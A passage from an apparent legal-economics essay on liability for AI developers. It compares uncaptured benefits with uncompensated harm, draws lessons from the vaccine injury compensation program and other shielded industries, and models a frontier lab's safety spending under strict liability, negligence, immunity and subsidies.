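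Several pieces of evidence suggest that AI labs' products have close substitutes. The average person in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used 2.6 different AI products, and the value people placed on their chatbot did not differ significantly by which one they used. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced models. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model. Clark expected open Chinese models to do so within a year and a half.

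The marginal benefit is larger if the rival is copying the first lab. If the rival would have needed two more years to build its tutor without the first lab's published research, the first lab's work added two years of benefit instead of three months. Outsiders would have trouble telling these cases apart, because a rival that releases a similar model soon afterward may have copied the first lab or made the same discovery on its own.

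The marginal benefit is also larger when a rule affects every lab. A court deciding one case can consider what that lab's release added, but a legislature has to consider that strict liability might delay rivals' releases too. Surveys suggest roughly how much users would lose from such a delay. American consumer surplus from AI grew by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. If growth was steady, a one-month delay to all releases would have lost users about $5.6 billion over that year, or 4% of their total surplus of roughly $150 billion. Users could lose much more if a rule led labs to abandon a useful kind of product permanently.

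Foreign competitors complicate this calculation. Weil warns that strict rules in one country could push AI development into countries with weaker ones. Users would then lose less than the domestic industry, because they could switch to foreign models. Victims might also lose, because a judgment is hard to enforce against a developer with few assets in the country where they were injured.

### Models that anyone can download

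Developers capture the smallest share of a model's benefits when they release its weights openly, because most users pay them nothing. Ramakrishnan describes further benefits. Researchers outside the company can study how the model works internally, which is usually impossible through a paid service that hides the weights. Free models may also keep a few large companies from controlling the technology, and American ones may give the United States more influence over how other countries use AI.

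Some of the benefit that developers fail to capture is a transfer, not a net gain. Suppose competition from a free model forces the owner of a paid chatbot with a million customers to cut its monthly price from $20 to $15. Customers gain $5 million a month, and the owner loses the same amount. Porat and Posner would not credit that amount to the free model's developer, because they count only net gains to society. They could count the benefit to people who had found AI too expensive and to those for whom the free model works better.

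The marginal benefit also depends on what people can already download. The first open model that can find serious software flaws may help thousands of organizations that could not afford a paid service. The tenth such model may add little, even if millions of people download it. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten the leading labs less than they seem to, because the labs' own models are also becoming cheaper to run. If so, some users of open models would have had an affordable alternative.

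Open release also makes it harder to hold the developer liable for harm. Someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer, so a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that hostile governments could use American model weights to improve their military and intelligence systems, and no ordinary lawsuit would make the developer pay for that. A developer of open models may therefore capture almost none of the benefit and bear almost none of the harm.

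### Harm that no court will charge

Even strict liability would leave out several kinds of harm.

Some harm affects so many people so slightly that nobody has a legal claim. Weil's examples are misinformation and interference in elections. Lee describes similar effects from older technologies, such as a patented system for filtering Facebook posts that deepens political division. He also mentions driverless vehicles that threaten the jobs of professional drivers. Lost jobs, like lost profits, need caution when counted as harm, because part of what drivers lose may reach passengers as cheaper rides. But the drivers still bear the loss, and they cannot sue a company for competing with them.

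Other harm has causes too remote for a court to trace. Weil imagines a leading lab that publishes details of how it trained a model. Competitors catch up, and other leading labs respond by moving faster and taking less care. The publication may have contributed to a later accident, but Weil thinks it would be neither practical nor appropriate to hold the first lab liable. Estimates of research spillovers would count the publication as a benefit to competitors, so someone using them could credit the lab for the information without accounting for the race it caused.

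The law also excludes some losses that are easy to measure and trace. Ramakrishnan points out that limits on claims for purely financial loss might make it harder to recover damages if the student in his example had broken into a bank and stolen a customer's money instead of emptying a cryptocurrency wallet. The amount stolen and the model's role could be the same in both cases.

Governments cause another part of the harm. Many have legal immunity for what they do with AI, and Weil doubts that having to pay damages would change their behavior even without that immunity, since officials respond more to politics than to money.

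Under a negligence rule, developers who take reasonable care also owe nothing for the harm that still occurs. This harm counts against the benefit they fail to capture, but nobody has calculated which is larger.

### Harm larger than a company's assets

Being judgment-proof weakens a developer's incentive to take care before anything goes wrong. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. The developer can choose one of three safety plans or do nothing.

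| Safety plan | Cost of plan | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive plan is best for society because its combined cost of safety and expected harm is $400 million, compared with $1.05 billion for the advanced plan and $2.01 billion for the basic one. But a strictly liable developer can lose at most $5 billion. It chooses the basic plan because its own combined cost of safety and expected liability is $60 million under that plan, compared with $75 million under the advanced plan and $205 million under the comprehensive one.

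If the disaster then happens, victims collect $5 billion of their $200 billion loss. The developer gets a 97.5% discount, and nobody has asked whether the model's benefits justify it. The discount also grows with the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines another developer, with less than $1 trillion, whose model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Releasing it in a more profitable way would raise the possible damage to $5 trillion. The developer would go bankrupt in either case, so the extra $4 trillion does not affect what it expects to pay.

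Small developers reach this limit much sooner. A university group with $2 million in assets could pay at most a fifth of the damages from a single attack that ruins $10 million of hospital equipment. Insurance and the punitive damages that Weil proposes would only partly solve this problem.

### The net balance

Surveys, falling prices and the history of other innovations are good evidence that AI users get more than they pay for, although the exact amount depends on how a minority of heavy users answered a hypothetical question. It is equally clear that developers do not pay for all the harm their models cause, because the law excludes some of it and bankruptcy limits what they pay for the rest.

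Hylton's model compares AI's external benefits with the residual harm AI does to strangers. None of the estimates above measures either quantity, so the sizes of both are mostly guesswork.

Catastrophic risk could outweigh everything else. Suppose AI gives strangers $20 billion of benefit a year and causes them $5 billion of ordinary harm. If it also carries a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm rises by $1 billion, and strangers still have an expected net gain of $14 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm rises by $100 billion, and they have an expected net loss of $85 billion. No record of past disasters shows which probability is closer to the truth.

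A legislature that wanted to base a liability offset on measured benefits would therefore have to rely mainly on consumer surplus, the part of the uncaptured benefit that gives the weakest reason to pay an injured stranger less.

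## What happened when vaccine makers and other industries were shielded

The argument for an offset is stronger for vaccines than for chatbots, because vaccines clearly benefit some people who never buy them. A child vaccinated against measles is less likely to catch it and infect a newborn too young for the shot, and the manufacturer cannot charge the newborn's parents. Vaccines also injure a few recipients, even when the manufacturer and the doctor have been careful. In 1986, Congress gave manufacturers broad protection from lawsuits over these injuries and created a fund to pay the injured. The fund's record and studies of other industries give some idea of what a similar arrangement for AI might do.

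### The lawsuits of the early 1980s

*A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*, by the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, describes three events that unsettled the vaccine business. In 1974, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Anita Reyes, who had contracted polio as an infant shortly after receiving Wyeth's polio vaccine. The court saw a strong argument for making even a blameless manufacturer bear such losses as a cost of doing business. In 1976, 45 million Americans were vaccinated against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and a small proportion developed a form of paralysis. In 1982, a television documentary alleged that the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), could do devastating damage to children.

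Engstrom reports that people filed 24 vaccine injury suits in 1980 and 144 in 1985. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that suits against three DTP makers rose from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984, while the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million, which brought total demands from about $43 million to $3.4 billion. The president of one manufacturer, Lederle Laboratories, told Congress in 1984 that DTP plaintiffs were demanding 200 times what the company had earned from selling the vaccine in 1983. Many plaintiffs lost, often because they could not prove that the vaccine had caused the injury, but companies and their insurers could not be sure that every plaintiff would lose.

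Manufacturers raised their prices or left the market. The wholesale price of DTP vaccine rose by more than 6,000% between 1970 and 1987, according to an estimate by the economist Richard Manning that Engstrom cites. Consumer prices roughly tripled over those years. Wyeth stopped making its whooping cough vaccine in June 1984, and six months later Connaught announced that it would do the same, citing the cost of insurance. That December, federal health officials asked doctors to postpone booster shots for older children so that infants would have enough vaccine. By 1986 the number of DTP makers had fallen from eight to two. The polio vaccine and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) each had only one maker.

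The *Regulation* article "Vaccines and Product Liability" (1985) warned that liability could keep existing and promising new vaccines from people who wanted them. It objected in particular to two 1984 verdicts based on the theory that the country should have had a different vaccine policy. Juries that saw one injured child, and none of the children the vaccine had protected, were in effect deciding which vaccines Americans should use.

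Liability was probably not the only reason that companies left. Danzon and Pereira found that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality also contributed to exits from American vaccine markets. A vaccine plant is expensive to run even when it makes few doses, so a small market may not support several manufacturers. The DTP vaccine never disappeared, and Connaught was selling it again by the end of April 1985. Some plaintiffs' lawyers accused the industry of creating a shortage to frighten Congress. The companies that stayed could charge much more for the vaccine, partly because states required children to have it before they started school. An AI developer with several competitors, whose customers are not required to buy its product, might find it harder to pass on the cost of lawsuits.

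### How the 1986 Act works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act replaced most suits against manufacturers with claims against the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) and Engstrom describe how a claim proceeds.

1. Each dose of a covered vaccine carries a 75-cent tax, which goes into a trust fund. The program now covers 16 vaccines.
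2. An injured person files a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. Until they have done so, they generally cannot sue a manufacturer, doctor or nurse for more than $1,000.
3. One of eight special masters, court officers who hear only vaccine cases, considers the petition. The petitioner does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective.
4. The petitioner does have to show that the vaccine probably caused the injury. The Vaccine Injury Table makes this easier by listing conditions and the time within which each should appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a DTP shot, for example, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. People with conditions outside the table need medical evidence of causation.
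5. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death and never pays punitive damages. It also pays the petitioner's lawyer, even if the petition fails, as long as there was a reasonable basis for it.
6. The petitioner can accept the judgment and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to an ordinary court. A petitioner who has waited 240 days without a decision can also withdraw and sue.

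According to government figures that Engstrom quotes, 99.8% of successful petitioners accepted their awards instead of suing. When people do sue, the Act presumes that a vaccine maker's warning is adequate if it meets federal standards, and it allows punitive damages only for fraud, intentional wrongdoing or other illegal activity.

In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act also blocks all claims of defective design. Hannah Bruesewitz had begun having seizures as a baby after a DTP shot. Her parents lost their claim in the federal program and sued in an ordinary court, arguing that the manufacturer should have sold a safer version of the vaccine. The Act bars suits over side effects that were "unavoidable" in a vaccine with proper preparation and warnings, and the parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design exists. The Court rejected that argument,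 though families can still sue over a contaminated batch.

A manufacturer's choice of design is often its most important precaution, but after *Bruesewitz* no jury will apply the Learned Hand test to a vaccine's design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that this would leave nobody to ensure that manufacturers improve their vaccines as science advances. The majority thought federal regulators and competition between manufacturers could do this.

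### What the fund has paid

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) is the federal agency that runs the program. According to its *Data & Statistics* (2026), people filed 30,096 petitions between 1988 and August 1, 2026. The program compensated 13,310 of them and dismissed 13,360. It spent about $5.7 billion, including lawyers' fees.

For petitions filed from 2006 through 2024, the program has compensated 11,050 people, while manufacturers distributed about 5.65 billion doses. That is almost two awards per million doses, but it is not a reliable injury rate, because some injured people never file and about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury.

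In fiscal year 2025, the program paid petitioners $142.9 million in 1,037 awards, an average of about $138,000. It paid another $63.8 million in lawyers' fees and costs, or 31% of its total payments. Manufacturers distributed an average of 297 million doses a year between 2006 and 2024. At that rate, the program's 2025 spending came to about 70 cents a dose, close to the 75-cent tax. The Act therefore moves the cost of compensated injuries from manufacturers to people who get vaccinated, or to the insurers and governments that pay for their shots. People who benefit without getting the vaccine, such as newborns, contribute nothing.

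The tax gives manufacturers little reason to make vaccines safer, because it does not depend on how many people a vaccine injures. The earlier tax gave them more reason. Kim and colleagues report that from 1988 to 1992 it was $4.56 on a dose of DTP and only 6 cents on a dose of DT, which lacks the whooping cough component that had caused most of the controversy. Buyers therefore had a financial reason to prefer DT. Since 1997, Congress has charged 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents.

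Supporters of the Act also promised petitioners quick, predictable decisions. A special master is supposed to decide within 240 days, not counting suspensions, but HRSA says the average case takes two to three years. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that the number of new petitions had risen by 62% in ten years, while the law still allowed only eight special masters. The $250,000 payment for a death has not changed since 1986, and inflation has reduced its value by about two-thirds.

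Engstrom doubts that the decisions are consistent. She cites a 1999 study of 786 published claims, which found that petitioners won 32.8% of the time before one special master and 65.8% before another. The court assigns most cases at random, so differences between the petitioners are unlikely to explain all of the gap. Nobody has made a good comparison with ordinary courts, which may be just as inconsistent. Engstrom is mainly arguing against a proposal for similar courts to hear medical malpractice cases. Reiss (2015), in *"A Dose of Reality" Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP*, argues that her findings are not a reason to end the vaccine program.

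The program has become more political in the last two years. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., can add injuries to the table or remove them. Some news reports have suggested that he may try to add autism, although large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. The Congressional Research Service says that opponents could challenge such a change in court. It also lists options for Congress, including more special masters and a tax that would apply automatically to newly recommended vaccines. In October 2026, Kennedy's department announced a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The payments could reveal injuries that doctors now overlook, but they could also produce many reports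 of illnesses that vaccines did not cause.

### The separate scheme for pandemic products

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a different law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. It lets the health secretary protect companies and people from liability when they make, distribute or administer products for a public health emergency, such as vaccines, drugs and tests. An injured person can sue only if willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Anyone else seeking compensation has to apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program.

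This program offers less than the older one. Health department officials decide claims themselves, and applicants generally have only a year to file. Successful applicants can recover medical costs and lost income that nobody else covers, but not pain and suffering or legal fees. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives the program's record up to June 1, 2026, shown here beside the older program's record up to August 1.

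| | Vaccine program | Pandemic program |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims found eligible | 13,310 | 149 |
| Eligible share of decisions | 50% | 2% |

Only 90 of the 149 eligible applicants had received money. Another 45 were waiting for officials to calculate their benefits, and 14 had no expenses that the program covers.

The 2% figure does not prove that the program rejects valid claims, because some applicants never sent their medical records and publicity around COVID-19 vaccines may have attracted many people whose illnesses had other causes. But a rejected applicant has almost no chance of suing the manufacturer. A legislature that shielded AI developers and promised a compensation fund could produce a similar result, because immunity would take effect immediately, while victims' payments would depend on deadlines, proof and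 future budgets.

### Supply, research and safety after the Act

The 1986 Act quickly reduced litigation. A Lederle executive told the trade publication Pink Sheet that new suits against DTP suppliers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989. Lederle also cut its price, and even with the $4.56 tax the vaccine cost 13% less than in 1986. The total price fell only modestly because buyers still paid for injuries, now through the tax instead of the manufacturer's price. The manufacturer gained mainly by trading an unpredictable cost for a fixed one. Lederle's president had told Congress in 1984 that unpredictability was the industry's fundamental problem.

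To test whether the Act increased supply, Kim and colleagues compared four childhood vaccines it covered with others it did not, using data on production, prices and clinical trials from 1980 to 1995. The Act was associated with about 4 million more doses a year of each covered type. It had no statistically clear effect on prices or on the number of clinical trials, which the researchers used to measure innovation.

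The increase in production began only in 1989. That year, medical experts began recommending a second dose of MMR, one of the four covered vaccines, which may explain part of the increase. Because only four vaccines were covered, a change in demand for one could have a large effect on the average.

The same researchers also looked at vaccines that Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, began to pay for in 1984 and 1993. Coverage was associated with as many as 20 million more doses a year and about three more clinical trials for each type of vaccine. They cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which found that Medicare's coverage of flu shots led companies to run more trials.

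These results support paying for benefits separately, since companies responded more when the government paid for their product than when it protected them from lawsuits. But the payments cost taxpayers far more. Medicare spent nearly $1.4 billion on three kinds of vaccine in 2019 alone. The study does not show which policy produces more vaccine per dollar.

The Act also did not bring many manufacturers back. Kim and colleagues found that the number of companies making each vaccine changed little during their study period, which they attribute to high fixed costs. Shortages have continued. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Price to Avoid Vaccine Shortages, Say Researchers* (2016) reports a Duke University study in which a 10% higher price was associated with a 1% lower probability of a shortage. The effect is small, but it suggests that weak profits can limit a vaccine's supply even when its manufacturer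 has little to fear from lawsuits.

None of these studies measured the Act's effect on vaccine safety. Congress left safety mainly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve vaccines before they are sold, and to monitoring after approval. Rizek (2025) notes in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* that the Act also required a national system for reporting adverse events and a federal vaccine office.

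The clearest improvement since then is that DTaP, a newer vaccine with fewer side effects, replaced DTP. According to HRSA, no DTP was distributed in the United States from 2006 through 2024. Manufacturers therefore replaced the vaccine that had brought them the most lawsuits, even though they had legal protection. But the FDA did not approve DTaP for infants until 1996, about 15 years after Japan began using a similar vaccine. Continued lawsuits might have brought the change sooner, or they might have driven vaccine makers out of the market.

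### Liability and innovation in other industries

Lawsuits can also encourage innovation, because a company may develop a safer product to avoid them. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, show this with a simple model of a company that already sells one product and is deciding how hard to work on a replacement. The best effort for the company gives the project a chance of success of

x = (b₂ − b₁) + (r₁ − r₂) × H

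where b₁ and b₂ are the profits from the old and new products before any liability, r₁ and r₂ are their chances of injuring someone, and H is what an injury is expected to cost the company. The first term is the extra profit, and the second is the saving in liability.

Suppose the new product would raise profit from 0.5 to 0.7 in the model's units, and the old one has a 20% chance of causing an injury.

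| New product's chance of causing an injury | Chance of success if H = 1 | Chance of success if H = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 30% | 10% | 0% |

Doubling the cost of an injury makes the company work harder on the safer product and abandon the riskier one. Abandoning it hurts society if it would have brought large benefits that nobody pays for, and the model leaves such benefits out.

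Galasso and Luo review the few large studies of this question. In 1993, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers' spending on research with their expected costs for liability insurance between 1980 and 1984. Where those costs were low or moderate, companies with higher costs spent more on research, mostly on products rather than manufacturing methods. Higher costs went with less research spending only where costs were very high. Viscusi and Moore concluded that liability usually encourages companies to design safer products. The pattern could also arise because companies that do more research tend to sell newer and riskier products.

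Galasso and Luo's 2017 study is less open to that objection because it followed changes in state law from 1985 to 2005. When a state capped what patients could win from doctors for pain and suffering, patents for medical devices fell by an average of 15%. The decline was largest in the medical fields where patients sue most often. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits probably had less reason to buy monitors and other equipment that help prevent mistakes. The most valuable patents did not decline, so the loss to patients may have been proportionally smaller. Reducing AI developers' liability could similarly weaken demand for safety tools made by other companies, such as software that checks an AI agent's actions.

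The implant industry had the opposite experience. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed and patients sued. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Many suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

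Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, excluding the kinds of implant involved in the lawsuits. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Afterward, implant patents fell substantially, and the gap grew over the next five years. In 1998, Congress exempted companies that supply materials for implants from liability, as long as they do not help design, make, test or distribute the implants.

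This is some of the best evidence that liability can suppress useful products when a company captures very little of their value. It also shows a weakness in using the negligence rule to solve this problem, because DuPont had to spend $40 million to establish that it owed nothing. An early dismissal would have helped it more than a careful trial. A university that releases a free model for others to build on is in a similar position, except that it decides how its model behaves, while DuPont did not design the implants.

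Under the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, manufacturers are generally not liable for accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old. In a 2012 study, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that once planes passed that age, accidents became less likely and pilots and owners took more care. Apparently, people had more reason to avoid a crash when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

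The result supports Shavell's point that liability can weaken victims' incentives to take care, but it applies mainly to victims who control the danger. A pilot can postpone a flight in bad weather, but the owner of a crypto wallet can do little to stop a thief from using a programming tutor. The law also left manufacturers open to lawsuits for a new plane's first 18 years, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of shielding a product from the day of its release.

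Congress capped and pooled the nuclear industry's liability instead of eliminating it. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of each large reactor buys private insurance, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers add up to roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to handle losses above that. In return for the cap, owners give up many of the usual legal defenses after a serious accident. The pool also gives each owner a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. No American accident has drawn on the pool, so nobody knows how well it would work. The Fukushima disaster in Japan cost roughly ten times as much as the pool would pay.

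### Whether a no-fault fund could work for AI

When Congress shielded vaccine makers, the FDA already had to approve their products, so safety did not depend only on the makers' good intentions. Ramakrishnan describes regulation of general-purpose AI models before release as "anemic" and expects tort law to be the main check on developers until that changes. Copying the vaccine shield for AI now would remove one of the main legal pressures on developers, with no comparable regulator to take its place. Galasso and Luo discuss the possibility of a federal agency first setting safety standards for AI, with approved products then exempt from some state claims.

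Approval would also be a weaker assurance of safety for AI than it is for vaccines. A vaccine has one purpose, and its formula stays the same until the manufacturer asks to change it. People use a general-purpose model in ways that nobody tested, and other companies modify it after its release. An agency might be able to approve a particular use, such as reading X-rays, with more confidence than it could approve a whole model.

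A list of injuries would be harder to write for AI than for vaccines. Researchers can compare how often a condition appears in people who did and did not get a vaccine, and many reactions occur within hours or days. There is no similar test for a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, or for a theft by someone who learned from several models and a library book. A few AI injuries could be listed. If a company's records show that its AI agent deleted a clinic's files or sent a payment to the wrong account, a fund could presume that the agent caused the loss. Other claims would need evidence of causation, and Engstrom names hard causation questions as a main reason the vaccine program stumbled. The program's special masters handle claims about 16 vaccines, while an AI fund would face nearly every kind of loss.

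Vaccine petitioners are mostly people who received the vaccine themselves, but someone who catches polio from a person who took the oral vaccine can also file a petition. An AI fund could make a similar exception for strangers harmed by AI, such as the wallet's owner. It would need better protection against fraud, though, because emptying one's own wallet and blaming a thief is much easier than faking polio.

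AI has no obvious equivalent of a vaccine dose to tax. The government could tax subscriptions or the amount of text a paid service processes, but a birthday card and a plan for attacking a hospital's network could contain the same amount of text and would then be taxed the same. A tax on sales would collect nothing from a developer that gives its model away.

A flat tax would also weaken the reward for safety. Suppose AI companies sell $100 billion of services a year and strangers suffer $500 million of harm, so the fund charges 0.5% of sales. A lab that makes a tenth of the sales and causes a tenth of the harm pays $50 million. If it halves the harm it causes, total harm falls to $475 million, the tax falls to 0.475%, and the lab pays $47.5 million. The lab has prevented $25 million of harm but saves only $2.5 million, while its competitors save the other $22.5 million.

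The fund could charge each lab according to its own record, as insurers do, but this works only for harms that are common enough to measure. It could also pay victims first and then sue any developer that had been careless. Victims with small losses would not have to pay for experts, and developers would still have a reason to take care. The Vaccine Act gives up most of that incentive, but Congress could keep it in a fund for AI harms.

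Even a well-designed fund would suit ordinary losses better than catastrophes. The vaccine program spends around $200 million a year on mostly small, fairly steady awards. A single AI disaster could cost a thousand times as much, so covering it would require something closer to the nuclear pool. But that pool spreads the cost over more than 90 reactors, and a handful of frontier labs could not spread it nearly as widely.

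A no-fault fund might also help people learn about dangers earlier. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages labs from investigating and disclosing risks, since whatever they find could become evidence against them. A lab would have less to fear if victims could collect compensation without proving what it knew, but this would not give it a reason to look. The Vaccine Act requires manufacturers and doctors to report certain adverse events, and an AI fund would probably need a similar duty for labs.

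## What each rule would do to safety spending at a frontier lab

In other industries, liability led some companies to design safer products and drove others out of the market. A frontier lab could respond either way, because it decides both whether to release a model and how much to spend on making it safe. A rule that leads the lab to make one decision well can lead it to make the other badly.

### One release under five rules

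In a hypothetical example, a lab can release a model that will earn it $100 million after ordinary costs and give other people $200 million of benefit. If the lab spends nothing extra on safety, the expected harm to strangers is $200 million. If it spends $60 million, the expected harm falls to $80 million. The $60 million prevents $120 million of expected harm, so the Learned Hand test requires the lab to spend it.

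A careful release is worth $160 million to society, which is $300 million of benefit minus $60 million for safety and $80 million of harm. A careless release is worth $100 million. The lab considers only its own profit or loss, which depends on the liability rule.

| Rule (amounts in millions) | Lab's result with care | Lab's result without care | What the lab does | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
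| Full strict liability | −$40 | −$100 | Does not release | $0 |
| Negligence | $40 | −$100 | Releases with care | $160 |
| Damages cut to one-third | $13 | $33 | Releases without care | $100 |
| Immunity | $40 | $100 | Releases without care | $100 |
| Strict liability and a $50 million subsidy | $10 | −$50 | Releases with care | $160 |

Under full strict liability, a careful release would cost the lab $140 million in safety spending and damages, so the lab would cancel the model. A negligence rule avoids this by excusing a careful lab from paying for the remaining $80 million of harm. A careless lab would still owe $200 million, so the $60 million of safety work is well worth its cost.

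Under immunity, the lab also releases the model, but it skips the safety work to save $60 million. If damages are cut to one-third, the lab still skips the work because it would reduce the damages the lab pays by only $40 million.

In the last row, the government pays the lab for releasing the model, and victims can still collect in full. Any subsidy above $40 million makes a careful release profitable. A negligence rule produces the same total value for society but leaves victims with $80 million of uncompensated harm. With the subsidy, victims recover their losses and taxpayers pay the lab $50 million.

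### Why no percentage discount works here

One-third may simply be the wrong discount. To check every other one, let s be the share of the harm that the lab has to pay for. In millions of dollars, the lab's results are:

With care: 100 − 60 − 80s = 40 − 80s

Without care: 100 − 200s

The lab prefers a careful release to a careless one only if 40 − 80s is greater than 100 − 200s, so s must be above one-half. It prefers a careful release to no release only if 40 − 80s is greater than zero, so s must be below one-half. No share meets both conditions. At exactly one-half, the lab breaks even whatever it does, so it has no reason to choose the careful release.

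This result depends on the figures. By the same algebra, some discount will work whenever the share of the lab's earnings that safety work takes up is smaller than the share of the harm it prevents. In the example both shares are 60%, so the discount just fails. If the safety work cost $30 million instead of $60 million, making the lab liable for between 25% and 87.5% of the harm would lead to a careful release, while full strict liability would still block the model. A legislature could then improve on full liability with a discount, but it would need a rough idea of the lab's costs to choose one.

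The example also treats safety as all or nothing. Suppose the $60 million pays for two measures. One costs $10 million and prevents $60 million of harm, and the other costs $50 million and prevents another $60 million. Each measure would save $30 million in damages for a lab that pays for half the harm, so the lab buys the cheaper one and skips the other. It then releases the model at a profit of $20 million, and society gains $150 million. That is only $10 million short of the best outcome, although victims still go without half their compensation. A real safety budget contains many such measures, and a lab with a liability discount skips the ones that cost almost as much as the harm they prevent.

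### When courts miss carelessness or harm

Negligence did well in the table because the court could tell whether the lab had done the safety work. If courts cannot observe the work at all, they treat careful and careless labs alike, and the lab gains nothing by spending the $60 million. If courts clear every lab, the lab releases without care, as it would under immunity. If they hold every lab liable, it doesn't release. Strict liability with a subsidy still works, because the court only has to measure the harm.

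This is a realistic worry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), harm can be difficult to trace to a specific design choice, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Developers, the companies that build applications on their models, and users also share responsibility.

But courts do not have to be very accurate for a negligence rule to work. Suppose that, because of court errors, a careful lab pays for 10% of the harm it causes and a careless lab pays for only 40%. The careful lab makes $32 million and the careless one $20 million, so a lab still earns more by taking care. That would change if careless labs paid for less than 34%.

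Careless labs might often escape liability because a plaintiff must prove both that the lab was careless and that the missing precaution caused the injury. If a lab skipped a test, for example, the plaintiff has to show that the test would have led the lab to fix the model or hold it back. Weil argues that this will be hard to prove for systems as opaque as AI models. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole category of reasonable claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a court may infer that the negligence caused it.

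Some harm never reaches a court. If half of all harm doesn't, full strict liability already acts as a 50% discount, and the lab in the example breaks even on every choice. Any further discount would lead it to release without care. Under negligence, the lab would still take care, because it would keep $40 million if careful but only break even if careless, after paying for $100 million of harm. It would do so as long as more than 30% of the harm reaches court, because taking care removes all of its liability, not just liability for the harm that care prevents.

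Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about disasters that would bankrupt a lab. In the earlier example of a developer with $5 billion and a possible $200 billion disaster, the developer chose the basic safety plan under strict liability, at a combined cost of $60 million in safety spending and expected damages. Under negligence, if courts accepted the advanced plan as reasonable care, the developer would choose that safer plan because it would pay $50 million and owe no damages. But if courts required the $200 million comprehensive plan, it would be cheaper for the developer to buy the basic plan and risk bankruptcy.

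He also expects a negligence rule to give a company's lawyers more influence over safety, because they can tell executives that following the best testing practices will help protect the company from a ruinous judgment, which it would not do under strict liability. After a disaster, either rule may encourage recklessness. A lab that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out another risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

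### When the release adds little

The case for releasing the model depends on the $200 million of benefit to other people. If a rival would supply most of that benefit anyway, the release might add only $20 million. A careful release would then bring $120 million of benefit and cost $140 million in safety work and harm, leaving society $20 million worse off.

Full strict liability now gives the right result, because the lab still expects to lose $40 million and cancels the model. Under negligence, the lab still makes $40 million from a careful release, so it goes ahead. Under immunity, it releases the model without care, and society loses $80 million.

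A $50 million subsidy would also bring about the unwanted release, but a subsidy equal to the benefit that the release adds would not. That subsidy would be $20 million here and would leave the lab with a $20 million loss, the same as society's. In the original example, it would be $200 million and would leave the lab with a $160 million gain, also the same as society's. The government can overestimate or underestimate the benefit by a large amount without changing the lab's decision, but it must be able to tell a release that adds a great deal from one that adds almost nothing.

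### What economists' models of AI liability assume

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which presents the best-known formal model of this problem, reaches a different conclusion about liability, mainly because its assumptions about benefits and beliefs differ. In the model, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone at once or test it first on a limited number of users. The algorithm may harm people who never bought it, and nobody knows in advance how badly.

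In the version published a year earlier, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) begin with a developer and a public who agree about the risks. Leaving aside harm to the users themselves, releasing the algorithm is worthwhile if

u ≥ (N + 1) × h

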